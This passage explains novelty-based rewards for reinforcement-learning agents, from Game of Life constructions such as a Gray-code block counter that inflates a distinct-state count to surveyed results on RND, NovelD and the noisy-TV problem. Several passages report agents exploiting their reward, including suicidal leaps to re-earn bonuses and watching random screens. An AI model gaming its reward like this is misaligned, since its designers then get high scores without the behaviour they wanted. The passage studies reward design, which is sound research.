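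Because the periods share a factor of 3, the agent reaches only a third of the 55,224 possible pairings of their forms. Periods without common factors avoid this loss. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas note that mathematicians have recently proved that Life has oscillators of every period. An agent with enough space could therefore use seven oscillators with periods of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. Each repeats within 17 steps, but together they produce 510,510 states.

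An agent that can edit the board can reach many distinct states without oscillators. Suppose the board has 20 sites for blocks, with at least two empty rows or columns between neighbouring blocks. At every step, the agent adds or removes a block at one site. The other blocks stay as they are because blocks are still lifes. Each site is either full or empty, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 configurations.

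The agent can visit every combination of filled and empty sites without a repeat by using an ordering called a Gray code. With two sites, A and B, it goes from an empty board to A, then AB, then B. To include a third site, C, it adds a block there and goes through the earlier list backwards with C still filled: BC, ABC, AC, C. Repeating this step for each new site doubles the number of states. With 20 sites, the agent makes 1,048,575 changes and reaches a new state every time. A 20 × 20 torus has room for these sites, and this count is over 480 times the longest random run reported for that board.

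This counter works only if the agent can change several cells at once. A single living cell on empty ground dies in the next generation, so an agent limited to one cell per step cannot build a block there. An agent that can change three cells per step can build one, because three cells in an L shape become a block in the next generation. It can also erase a block by removing two of its cells, since the remaining two then die.

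If the agent can change only one cell per step, it needs a different switch. On a 6 × 6 board, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas found that 8 of the 36 possible one-cell changes to a block have no lasting effect, while 16 wipe it out. Another 8 turn it into a beehive, a still life of six cells, and the last 4 turn it into a boat, which has five. The boat works as a switch because the change is easy to undo. If the agent adds a living cell that touches a corner of the block diagonally, the next generation is a boat. If the agent then removes either of the boat's two cells that were not in the original block, the block returns to the same place two generations later.

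Twenty blocks can therefore act as 20 switches even for an agent that changes one cell at a time, although the boats need slightly more space. Turning a block into a boat takes one step, and turning it back takes two. The intermediate states are also new, so every step reaches a new state. Over the full Gray code, the agent visits 1,572,863 distinct states in 1,572,862 steps. Earle's agents could not use this switch because they could only bring cells to life, and turning a boat back into a block requires killing a cell.

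### Merging states that differ by a symmetry

A designer might not want to count a glider in a new position as a new state. Another state abstraction would count two states as one if some shift, rotation or reflection of the board turns one into the other. An n × n torus has n² shifts, and each can be combined with any of eight rotations and reflections (including leaving the board as it is), giving 8n² symmetries. To merge states on a 20 × 20 board, a program could generate all 3,200 versions of each state and keep whichever comes first in a fixed order.

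The glider's score then falls to two on a square board of any size. After two generations the glider is a shifted mirror image of itself, so only two of its four shapes count as different. On a rectangular board that isn't square, the diagonal reflection is not a symmetry, so the score is four.

Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Symmetry-resolved periods in a cyclic-dominance automaton*, give a general formula for this effect. They write the full period of a repeating pattern as

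T = T′ × m

where T′ is the period after merging and m is the number of times the pattern must go through that shorter cycle to return exactly to its starting state. For a glider on a square board, T′ is 2 and m is 2n, which gives 4n. The shorter period belongs to the pattern, while m depends on how the pattern fits the board.

Muñoz and Nuño tested this on an automaton with three colours, each of which beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A cell takes the colour that beats its own if at least three of its eight neighbours have that colour. One family of patterns contains a pair of spirals that turn in opposite directions. These patterns repeat every 8 steps if position and rotations of the three colours are ignored. On boards from 9 × 9 to 40 × 40, this period is always 8, but the full period varies between 24 and 960. A plain state count would therefore reward the same spirals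 up to 40 times as much on one board as on another. Life has no colours to rotate, but a pattern that moves around a torus raises its count in the same way.

Some of the longest loops on small Life boards also shrink. The period-220 pattern on the 10 × 10 board moves one cell diagonally every 22 generations, so merging leaves at most 22 states. *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), describes a cycle of 48 patterns on an 8 × 8 torus. The starting pattern reappears as its mirror image after 24 generations, so at most 24 states remain. The 132-pattern cycle on the same board may shrink too. Another OEIS entry, *The number of rows with alive cells in the n-th generation*, shows that the number of occupied rows repeats every 66 generations. This would happen if the second half of the cycle were a shifted or reflected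 copy of the first, but the row counts alone do not prove that it is.

The number of distinct states falls much less for the two oscillators. Their periods differ, so a symmetry that turns one of their joint states into another must map each oscillator to itself. If the agent places them so that no shift, rotation or reflection of the board maps each to itself, all 18,408 states remain distinct. Even in the worst position, such a symmetry returns every cell to its place within four applications, so at least a quarter of the states, or 4,602, remain distinct.

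If a 20 × 20 board holds nothing but the block counter, merging can remove many of the counter's states. For example, all the configurations with a single block become one state. Since each state has at most 3,200 versions, at least 328 of the 1,048,576 states must remain, and an irregular arrangement of sites leaves far more. The agent can prevent the merging by adding an eater, a still life of seven cells with no symmetry of its own, and never touching it. Any symmetry that turned one configuration into another would have to leave the eater exactly where it is, and only the symmetry that changes nothing does that, so all 1,048,576 states count separately. A 20 × 20 torus has room for the eater and the 20 blocks.

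Merging states by symmetry removes the novelty that comes from moving the same pattern around, but not the novelty that comes from combining independent parts, because a shift or reflection acts on the whole board and cannot change one block without the others. An 8 × 8 board still has at least 2^55 different states after merging, and visiting them all at a million steps a second would take more than 1,100 years.

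### Unbounded evolution and innovation

Researchers in artificial life face a similar problem in defining *open-ended evolution*, a process that keeps producing new things. A computer model has finitely many states, so a closed, deterministic model must eventually repeat. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) address this by looking at one part of a larger system, which they call the organism, and treating the rest as its environment.

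An organism shows *unbounded evolution* if its sequence of states, or the sequence of rules that drives it, goes on without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of the same organism in isolation. It shows *innovation* if no isolated organism could produce its sequence of states. The paper counts a run as open-ended only if it meets both conditions. The second condition is meant to exclude a small window on a larger automaton with one fixed rule, where everything new may come from outside the window.

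The organisms in the simulations were rows of three to seven cells, joined at the ends. Each cell updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, which makes 2^8 = 256 rules. An isolated row of w cells with a fixed rule must begin to repeat within 2^w steps, or between 8 and 128 steps for these organisms. Adams and colleagues let the rule change during the run in three ways:

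- **By comparison:** the program compared how often each combination of three cells appeared in the organism and in a second row, the environment. If a combination was present in the organism and at least as common there, the program reversed the rule's outcome for it.
- **By copying:** the organism's rule at each step was a copy of the state of an eight-cell environment.
- **At random:** each of the rule's eight outcomes had a 50 per cent chance of being reversed at every step.

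In the first two designs, the environment itself followed a fixed rule. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended.

| Cells in the organism | Comparison, environment of equal size | Comparison, environment 2.5 times as large | Copying | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
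| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

Copying worked best for small organisms but declined steeply as organisms grew. With eight-cell organisms, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs using either copying or random changes. An eight-cell environment soon starts to loop, so the rules it supplies loop too. Random runs all ended up alternating between a row of zeros and a row of ones. The comparison method held up better and improved with larger environments, and Adams and colleagues conclude that only this method scales. That conclusion rests on five widths, and the figures for equal-sized environments fluctuate without a clear trend.

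"Unbounded" also has a limited meaning here. In the comparison design with three cells in each row, the organism only has to go more than 8 steps before repeating. The whole system must begin to repeat within 16,384 steps, because it has 8 organism states, 256 possible rules and 8 environment states (8 × 256 × 8 = 16,384).

Unbounded evolution also doesn't imply a high distinct-state count. A row of three cells can never show more than eight states, however long its sequence goes without repeating. It satisfies the definition by returning to old states and then moving to different states than it did before. A small organism can therefore meet the definition and still have a low count, because the count rises only with new states, not with new sequences of old ones.

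More than 99 per cent of the copying and random runs met the definition of innovation, as did between 30 and over 99 per cent of the comparison runs, depending on size. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the condition look trivial. They suggest measuring how often the rule changes instead, because changes were more frequent in runs that took longer to repeat, but they leave the idea for later work.

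The definitions of unbounded evolution and innovation both apply to an agent that edits a Life board, with the board as the organism and the agent as its environment. Confirming unbounded evolution on an 8 × 8 board would take 584,000 years. Innovation requires only one edit that changes the next state, because an isolated Life board could never follow the resulting sequence of states. The block counter meets this definition on its first move.

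In *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, Adams (2021) later let both rows change their rules. Each row had three cells, and the study ran every combination of starting states and rules for 16 steps. Each row's rule depended on its own state, the other row's state, both, or a random choice among these at every step. For each arrangement, Adams used six mappings from states to rules, chosen for high or low complexity where a fixed mapping made complexity measurable.

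No run was open-ended when the rule depended on the other row or on both rows. The random choice produced open-ended runs with every mapping. Some runs were also open-ended when a row's rule depended only on its own state, which is puzzling because the row's state then determines its next state. After the first step, which uses a separate starting rule, the row should behave like any isolated row and pass through at most eight states before repeating.

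The complexity of the mapping had little or no effect on the complexity of the rows' behaviour. Adams also states that neither unbounded evolution nor innovation requires individual states to become more complex over time, a point the earlier paper had made about innovation. This follows from the definitions, since a sequence of simple states can still be new. The random runs did have complex states by the study's measure, but a three-cell row has so few states that the runs are weak evidence about larger systems. The block counter is a clearer example, because its millionth state is still an arrangement of blocks.

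### What the finite board rules out

If the agent only chooses the starting pattern, a finite board rules out the "true continuous novelty" that one respondent first guessed would result. The agent must look for a long transient, a long loop or both. The designer can also make a lone glider unattractive by choosing a square board and a horizon much longer than 4n. A small board has little space for separate oscillators, so a high score probably requires a starting pattern that develops in a long and complicated way nobody could predict. This is close to what the respondents hoped for, although most of the long runs found so far end in still lifes and blinkers.

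A larger board weakens this protection because it has room for more oscillators. The pair with periods of 177 and 312 gets a perfect score at any horizon below 18,408 steps, and adding another oscillator with a suitable period can multiply that limit. The balance between oscillators and long transients is unknown. Kagey's list of the longest runs stops at 7 × 7, and an 8 × 8 board has too many starting patterns to try one by one.

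A finite board does little to limit an agent that edits it at every step, because the number of blocks the counter needs grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Ten blocks provide 1,024 states, enough for a perfect score over 1,000 steps, and 20 are enough for a million. A longer horizon stops the counter only if the board is too small to hold a few more blocks.

A very small board limits an editing agent, since a 3 × 3 board has only 512 configurations. But a full score over a long horizon then shows only that the agent reached all of them. Restricting the edits has more effect than restricting the board. An agent that can change only one cell per step cannot build blocks on empty ground, and one that can only bring cells to life cannot turn a boat back into a block by removing a cell. These limits prevent those constructions, but a trained agent might find others.

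## Experiments with novelty bonuses in simulated environments

Most experiments with novelty rewards have used mazes, Atari games and small grid worlds. An agent in training has to find high-scoring behaviour by trial and error, guided only by the rewards it collects, whereas someone who knows the rules of Conway's Game of Life can work out the block counter on paper.

### Turning a count into a training signal

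In a small environment, a program can keep a table of N(s), the number of times the agent has visited each state s. It then adds a bonus to the task reward:

r = r_task + β/√N(s)

The constant β sets the weight of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit to a state earns 1 point, the fourth earns half a point and the hundredth earns a tenth. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues say theoretical work by Strehl and Littman (2008) inspired their own bonus of this form.

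A table is of little use when the agent sees Atari screens, because the same picture may never appear twice and every screen then looks new. Bellemare and colleagues proposed *pseudo-counts* in 2016 to deal with this. They replace the table with a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens that came before it. The program notes the probability p of the current screen, trains the model on that screen once, and notes the new probability p′. If the model were a plain table in which the screen made up N of n visits, the probability would rise from N/n to (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

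N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 2 to 3 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 2.1 per cent, the pseudo-count is about 19.6, because the extra example barely changed the model. A screen that has never appeared can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles many earlier ones.

*Random network distillation* (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes a novelty bonus without counting visits to states. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers from the same observation. The bonus is the second network's squared error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations and to shrink as the network trains on similar ones.

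A designer can also group states into coarse cells and count those. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) divides Atari game worlds into square tiles, reads the character's position from the game's memory, and gives one point for each tile the character touches for the first time. Most games used tiles 16 units wide, but Kangaroo used tiles of 3 units because the character has to climb levels that are only 23 units high. A 16-unit tile would have covered most of that height.

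Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues presented in 2019, keeps an archive of the cells it has reached, returns to one of them, explores from there and adds any new cells it finds. In the basic version, a cell was a shrunken, low-detail screenshot, so the program didn't need to be given the character's position. As in Kangaroo, cell size matters because very fine cells fill the archive with near-duplicates, while very coarse ones can hide progress that the search needs to build on.

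### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that return

A lifelong count never goes down, so a bonus based on it shrinks each time the agent returns to a state. This helps at the end of training, when only the task reward should matter, but the bonus can disappear too early. *Deep Curiosity Search* describes an agent that explores a hallway with a locked door long before it finds the key elsewhere. If the count ignores whether the agent is holding the key, the agent now earns almost no bonus in the hallway and has little reason to go back and open the door. An episodic bonus resets each game, so the agent would earn as much for visiting the hallway in the thousandth game as in the first.

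*Deep Curiosity Search* tested three rules for resetting the record of visited tiles in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must cross rooms full of hazards before earning any points. When the program cleared the record at the start of each game, agents reached a median score of 3,500. When it never cleared the record, they scored nothing, probably because the bonus for new tiles faded before they could learn from it. They also scored nothing when it cleared the record after each lost life. Videos showed these agents making "suicidal leaps" onto new tiles and dying, which let them earn the bonus for the same tiles again.

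Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues combined the two kinds of novelty by multiplying them:

bonus = episodic novelty × min(max(α, 1), 5)

To compute the episodic part, the program compares the current observation with those stored since the episode began. It adds up the similarities to the nearest ones and uses the total in place of N in 1/√N. The lifelong part, α, is an RND error scaled so that an observation of average novelty gets 1. The episodic bonus is multiplied by α, limited to between 1 and 5, so lifelong novelty can raise the bonus but cannot reduce it, and the bonus does not disappear as training continues.

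Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD*, made the opposite choice. Their bonus depends on the RND error n before and after a move from state s to state s′:

bonus = max[n(s′) − 0.5 × n(s), 0] on the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise

A move from a familiar state with an error of 0.2 to a new one with an error of 2 earns 1.9 points. A move between two familiar states earns 0.1, so most of the reward is at the edge of the explored area. The first-visit rule stops the agent from stepping back and forth across that edge. As the whole environment becomes familiar, both errors approach zero and the bonus fades, even though the record of first visits resets each episode.

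### Results in mazes and games

An early experiment on novelty used evolution instead of reinforcement learning. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze in 400 time steps. One version of the search favoured robots that finished close to the goal. Another, called *novelty search*, ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished. It scored each robot by the average distance from its final position to the 15 nearest final positions among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. A third version selected robots at random.

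Novelty search, goal-directed search, and random selection each had 40 runs of up to 250,000 trials in each of two mazes. In the easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. The harder maze had dead ends that came close to the goal but didn't lead to it. Novelty search succeeded there in 39 of its 40 runs, random selection in 4, and goal-directed search in 3.

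This is strong evidence that rewarding progress towards a goal can trap a search, and that rewarding novelty can help it escape. But Lehman and Stanley chose the maze to be deceptive, and they measured novelty by final position, which also determines whether a robot has reached the goal. Their score also differs from the distinct-state count, because a robot that toured the whole maze and returned to its starting point would score no higher than one that never moved.

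*Deep Curiosity Search* uses a reward much closer to the count of distinct states. On Montezuma's Revenge, over 25 runs, its agents matched two pseudo-count methods, which scored 3,439 and 3,705, while the same learning algorithm without the bonus almost never scored. The best agent visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. The bonus also nearly doubled the median score on Seaquest, from 1,791 to 3,443, although Seaquest has a single small arena and frequent rewards. Agents with the bonus outscored both pseudo-count methods on Amidar, Freeway, Gravitar and Tutankham, but fell far behind on some other games. One of the pseudo-count methods scored 15,806 on Private Eye and 1,356 on Venture, where agents with the bonus scored 1,105 and 12.

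The agents in those experiments also received a map of the tiles they had visited. Without it, the median score on Montezuma's Revenge fell, though at least a quarter of the runs did as well as before. This fits the theoretical point that an agent may need a record of the states it has visited to reach new ones efficiently.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained an agent to learn which features of the screen its own actions affected and judged novelty by those features, so they no longer needed to read the character's position from the game's memory. On Pitfall!, the agent explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before it received its first game reward. Its average score was 8,400, while earlier methods had scored nothing without human demonstrations, hand-made features or control over the state of the game. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 10,400, the same as a similar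 agent with only an RND bonus. These averages come from three runs per game, each lasting 35 billion frames.

In a simpler version of the agent, adding the lifelong factor raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 3,000 to 8,700. The score on Pitfall! fell from 15,200 to 9,400, but scores on that game varied widely between runs, so the factor may not have caused the drop. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest possible reasons for it, including that many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, so new rooms earn little, and that the timer on the screen makes old rooms look new. The clock in MiniHack causes the same problem.

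Lifelong bonuses have another weakness, which the Go-Explore developers called *detachment*. An agent uses up the novelty near the entrance to one promising area, moves to another, and then has no reward to lead it back. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with four separate corridors of 40, 10, 30 and 10 cells that share an entrance. They gave no task reward and compared their bonus with a count bonus and with RND. The table gives the average number of visits to each corridor, in thousands, over four runs. Entropy is highest, at 2 bits, when all four corridors get equal shares of the visits.

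| Bonus | 40 cells | 10 cells | 30 cells | 10 cells | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 66 | 8 | 23 | 13 | 1.06 |
| RND | 0.2 | 70 | 0.2 | 26 | 0.24 |
| NovelD | 27 | 23 | 31 | 26 | 1.96 |

The RND agents barely entered the two longest corridors. NovelD spread its visits almost equally over the four corridors, so a cell in a short corridor got several times as many visits as one in the longest. Equal visits to all 90 cells would give an entropy over corridors of about 1.75 bits. The result shows that NovelD keeps returning to every branch, which detachment would prevent.

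Zhang and colleagues also tested their bonus, NovelD, on MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. Their agents solved every static task within 120 million steps, while the four other exploration methods they tried earned nothing on half the tasks. One of those methods does better with 500 million steps. Removing the first-visit rule, the episodic part of NovelD, made its results worse.

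### When a bonus changes which policy is best

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with six steps left. An exit three cells away ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, and a dead end of six new cells runs in the other direction. If each new cell earns a bonus of β, going to the exit is worth 1 + 3β and walking into the dead end is worth 6β, so the dead end is better when β is above 1/3. A lifelong bonus will eventually fall below that threshold if the agent keeps visiting these cells, but an episodic bonus does not shrink from one episode to the next.

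In Pong, a single-policy agent with the bonus from *Never Give Up* ended with an average score of −9.4, so it usually lost, while the same kind of agent without the bonus scored 20.9 out of a possible 21. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues avoided most of this drop in score by training 32 policies in one network, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3. They then played for points using the policy with weight 0, which scored 19.6.

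Another solution is to choose a bonus that cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds for *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state a value Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. When these payments are added up over an episode of N steps, the terms in the middle cancel:

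F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is always zero at the end, the total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the theorem that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. The survey also notes that intrinsic rewards may not be potential-based, so they can change the optimal policy.

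The first-visit bonus nearly fits the form of potential-based shaping. With γ = 1, let the potential be the number of distinct states visited so far. It rises by 1 when the agent reaches a new state and otherwise stays the same, so the shaping reward equals the first-visit bonus. But this potential depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. Its final value also differs between policies, so the total shaping reward no longer cancels when policies are compared.

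In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Gupta and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on more than the current state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) develops the method further and gives a condition on the end of the episode that is enough to preserve the optimal policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the conversion lets the agent keep its bonuses until the last step and then takes them all away. At the junction, the exit is now worth 1 + 3β − 3β = 1 and the dead end is worth 6β − 6β = 0, so the exit is better for any β.

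In two small test environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, Forbes and colleagues found that the conversion kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training. But discounting makes the final deduction very large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a single point earned 1,000 steps earlier takes a deduction of about 23,000 points, and the algorithm has to learn from rewards of both sizes. The conversion also would not work for the forum proposal, because without a task reward every policy would end up with the same total, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a varied board to an empty one.

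These guarantees concern the best policy, which training may not find. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested this with a grid that contains an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to discover the path by trial and error and remember it. They trained six kinds of neural network with no bonus, with the elliptical bonus of Henaff and colleagues (E3B), or with NovelD, and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the percentage success rates for GRU, an older type of network with memory, and RetNet, a newer one.

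| Task reward | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 14 | 18 | 16 | 56 |
| Success, with a small cost for steps off the path | 0 | 17 | 0 | 55 |
| Success, with points for progress along the path | 31 | 18 | 75 | 61 |
| Success, with points for returning to known tiles | 3 | 18 | 7 | 55 |

The small penalty for stepping off the path does not change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. Yet it reduced the success rate of all six networks to zero, as the agents stayed on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. Both bonuses got the networks with memory moving again, although neither bonus is potential-based, so neither is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. NovelD's bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty for a step off the path, so it did not work simply by outweighing the penalty.

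When the task reward already guided the agent along the path, E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with memory. NovelD, which rewards only first visits, interfered much less. Even when the task rewarded only success, E3B lowered the success rate of a network without memory from 6 per cent to almost zero, because finding the path does not help an agent that cannot remember it.

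The same bonuses had different effects in two other environments. In one, the agent had to look at an object near the start and later choose the matching side of a junction. E3B raised GRU's success rate from chance (50 per cent) to 92 per cent. In the other, the agent watched a fixed sequence of symbols and repeated it backwards. Neither bonus made a meaningful difference, because nothing the agent did could change what it saw. A good result with a novelty bonus in one simulator is therefore weak evidence that the bonus will help in another.

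### Coverage as the goal

Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) make coverage the training objective in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*. They train an agent before it is given a task, so that it will later find rare rewards sooner. Their method, ROVER, uses the share of time d(s) that a policy spends in each state, with early steps counting for more. In a small environment, it minimises the sum of d(s)², which is the chance that the agent is in the same state at two moments picked at random. An agent that divides its time equally among four states scores 0.25, while one that spends 70 per cent of its time in one state and 10 per cent in each of the others scores 0.52.

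To compute these shares, ROVER learns a model of how actions change the state. The model's prediction is close to zero for actions unlike any in its data, so under the objective these actions would seem to avoid crowded states without penalty. ROVER therefore models such actions as leading to an imaginary state with an adjustable penalty. In a demonstration where the model learned only from the latest batch of data, agents without this state kept losing and rediscovering the first few rooms. Agents with it moved on to new rooms and still returned to the old ones.

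Pratticò and colleagues compared ROVER with five other methods, including RND, in a grid world where corridors connect a central room to the rooms around it. Several of the other methods found many states during training but ended with policies that stayed mostly in one region. In a row of five rooms and in a maze, ROVER reached full coverage in fewer steps than the other methods. Its final policy could then cover the same environment again in about a tenth of the steps it had taken to explore from scratch. The researchers built these small environments to provoke the failures they were studying and do not claim that ROVER works at scale.

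Like the older entropy methods, ROVER averages over many episodes, so a policy can score well even if no single run visits many distinct states.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026) used a reward that includes the number of distinct states visited. To model a machine mathematically, engineers drive it with an input signal and record how it responds, and the model may be wrong in conditions that the recording leaves out. Witmeur and colleagues trained agents to choose the input for two simulated systems, a mass on a spring and the electrical-style Van der Pol oscillator. They divided each system's two state variables into a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The agent gets 1 point for entering a cell for the first time, plus 1/√N at every step, where N is the number of visits to the current cell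 so far.

The first part is the first-visit bonus, which Witmeur and colleagues left undiscounted, so it adds up to the number of distinct cells visited. The second part, the 1/√N term, dominates the total. The agent's run on the spring earned 4,820 points, and the grid has only 900 cells, so more than 80 per cent of those points must have come from the second part. The experiment therefore mostly tests a reward for spreading visits evenly.

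They compared the result with three standard signals of the same maximum strength. Coverage in the table is the area enclosed by the visited states, as a percentage of the region of interest. Unevenness measures how much the spacing between those states varies, so lower is better.

| Input | Spring: coverage | Spring: unevenness | Van der Pol: coverage | Van der Pol: unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
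| Multisine with low peaks | 18.8 | 1.09 | 36.9 | 1.77 |
| Swept sine | 45.0 | 1.44 | 30.6 | 1.43 |
| Space-filling multisine | 47.3 | 1.99 | 35.8 | 1.75 |
| Trained agent | 71.7 | 0.52 | 30.5 | 1.28 |

On the spring, the agent's signal covered far more of the state space than any other and did so more evenly, though it left one large gap in the middle. The agent learned to push at close to the spring's natural frequency while varying the strength, a kind of signal engineers already knew to be effective. On the Van der Pol system, its signal covered less than the two multisines and about as much as the swept sine, but it spaced its states most evenly and left the smallest gaps relative to the area it covered. The coverage reward led to sensible behaviour that nobody had described in advance. It helped that the state had only two variables and the engineers cared about both, so the agent could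 not earn reward by varying something irrelevant.

Witmeur and colleagues have not yet fitted models to the data from each signal, so they do not know whether the extra coverage makes the models better. Even if it does, the coverage would be valuable there as training data for a model. The same limit applies to the other experiments, which measure coverage or task success in simulators that the researchers chose. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also trained agents without any game reward, and these agents still scored above human level on average on five Atari games with frequent rewards. They attribute this to a close match between curiosity and the points that game designers award, since staying alive and exploring what the agent can control tends to earn points in such games. A Life board has no points, so testing whether a high count of distinct states is worth having would require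 a separate measure of what people find interesting, which none of these experiments collected.

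## Experiments that add noise to test novelty bonuses

The mazes and games in those experiments were mostly predictable, so an agent that looked for unfamiliar states often found something useful. Other researchers have added a source of randomness to the environment, usually a simulated television, to see whether it stops the agent from exploring.

### The noisy-TV problem

Many curiosity bonuses depend on a dynamics model, a neural network that learns to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The agent earns more when the prediction is worse. One such bonus is the *surprisal*,

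r = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened next. As the model learns about a room, p approaches 1 there and the bonus approaches zero. A coin toss is different, because even a perfect model gives each side a probability of 1/2. The agent therefore earns 1 bit per toss for ever. As Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out, the expected bonus under a perfect model equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent seeks out the most random events it can find. This is the noisy-TV problem, which *Reinforcement Learning* also calls a stochastic trap.

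Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the problem formally. They write the next observation as

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where s′ is the new state, a is the action, g is a fixed function that the agent can learn, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the environment works. Uncertainty about g is *epistemic*, which means that more data reduces it. Uncertainty about ε is *aleatoric*, and no amount of data reduces it. A bonus fails when it pays for ε as if there were something to learn, and the failure gets worse as the noise grows.

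This can happen even in a deterministic environment. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple, or an incomplete view of the state can make predictable events look random to the agent.

### A maze with a television

Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in the games they tested, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room 3D maze and earned one point for reaching a goal in the furthest room. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or do nothing. It never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

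The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning "drastically", although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. The results are learning curves from a few runs, so they show that a television can cause a long delay but not how often it stops an agent altogether. These agents also had a task reward to draw them away from the screen, which an agent rewarded only for novelty would lack.

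### How different bonuses respond

Hou and colleagues distinguish *state noise*, which is present whatever the agent does, from *action-triggered noise*, which the agent can switch on. If static covers part of every observation, every observation is new, so an exact count fails as it did with the clock in MiniHack. Prediction error rises by roughly the same amount everywhere. Both bonuses become less useful for exploring the maze, though neither gives the agent a reason to prefer the static. Random network distillation (RND) also gives the agent no reason to favour one action over another here, though its bonus may fall as the predictor adapts to static in general.

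An agent that can choose when to see the noise can use it to collect the bonus. State noise can also allow this if it comes from one place, such as a flickering wall that the agent can turn towards.

Whether the pictures repeat also matters. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) describes a screen that shows unique images indefinitely, which would keep a count rising forever. With a fixed set of pictures, a lifelong count stops rising once the agent has seen them all, while an episodic count starts again in each episode. Prediction error never disappears, because an agent that knows every picture may still be unable to predict which comes next. With the block counter, the count keeps rising but prediction error disappears, because a model that has learned how blocks respond to edits can predict every step.

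RND should avoid the trap when pictures repeat. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the information or capacity to give the right answer, and training that fails to find the best model. Only a lack of examples indicates novelty. RND's predictor takes each picture as input, and the same picture always has the same right answer, so the order of the pictures doesn't matter.

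This removes the randomness in the answer but not the supply of new examples. If the screen keeps producing new pictures, the error falls only as far as the predictor generalises from old ones. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that how fast the RND bonus fades with repeated visits is not well defined, because it depends on how the network trains. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a 3D maze where the agent carried a television and could watch it at any time. Watching television still earned the highest bonuses, and of the methods tested, only a modified version of RND did better than an agent with no bonus.

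### A thousand pictures or fifty rooms

Suppose an agent stands at one end of a corridor of 50 rooms, beside a screen. At each step, it can enter the next room or switch the screen to one of 1,000 equally likely pictures. Each room and each picture counts as one observation. In 50 steps, walking gives the agent 50 distinct observations. The chance that a particular picture never appears in 50 switches is 0.999⁵⁰, so watching gives it an expected

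1,000 × (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) ≈ 48.8

distinct observations. Walking is better, but only by about one. With 52 steps, watching is already ahead, with an expected 50.7, because the corridor has run out of rooms. With 100 steps, watching gives 95.2. The agent would do best to watch for 50 steps and then walk for 50, which gives 98.8, but that is a small gain for crossing the whole corridor.

The screen is also easier to learn about, because the agent can collect pictures by repeating one action but must choose to walk on 50 times in a row to see the last room. If it moved at random between neighbouring rooms for 50 steps, it would see fewer than ten rooms on average.

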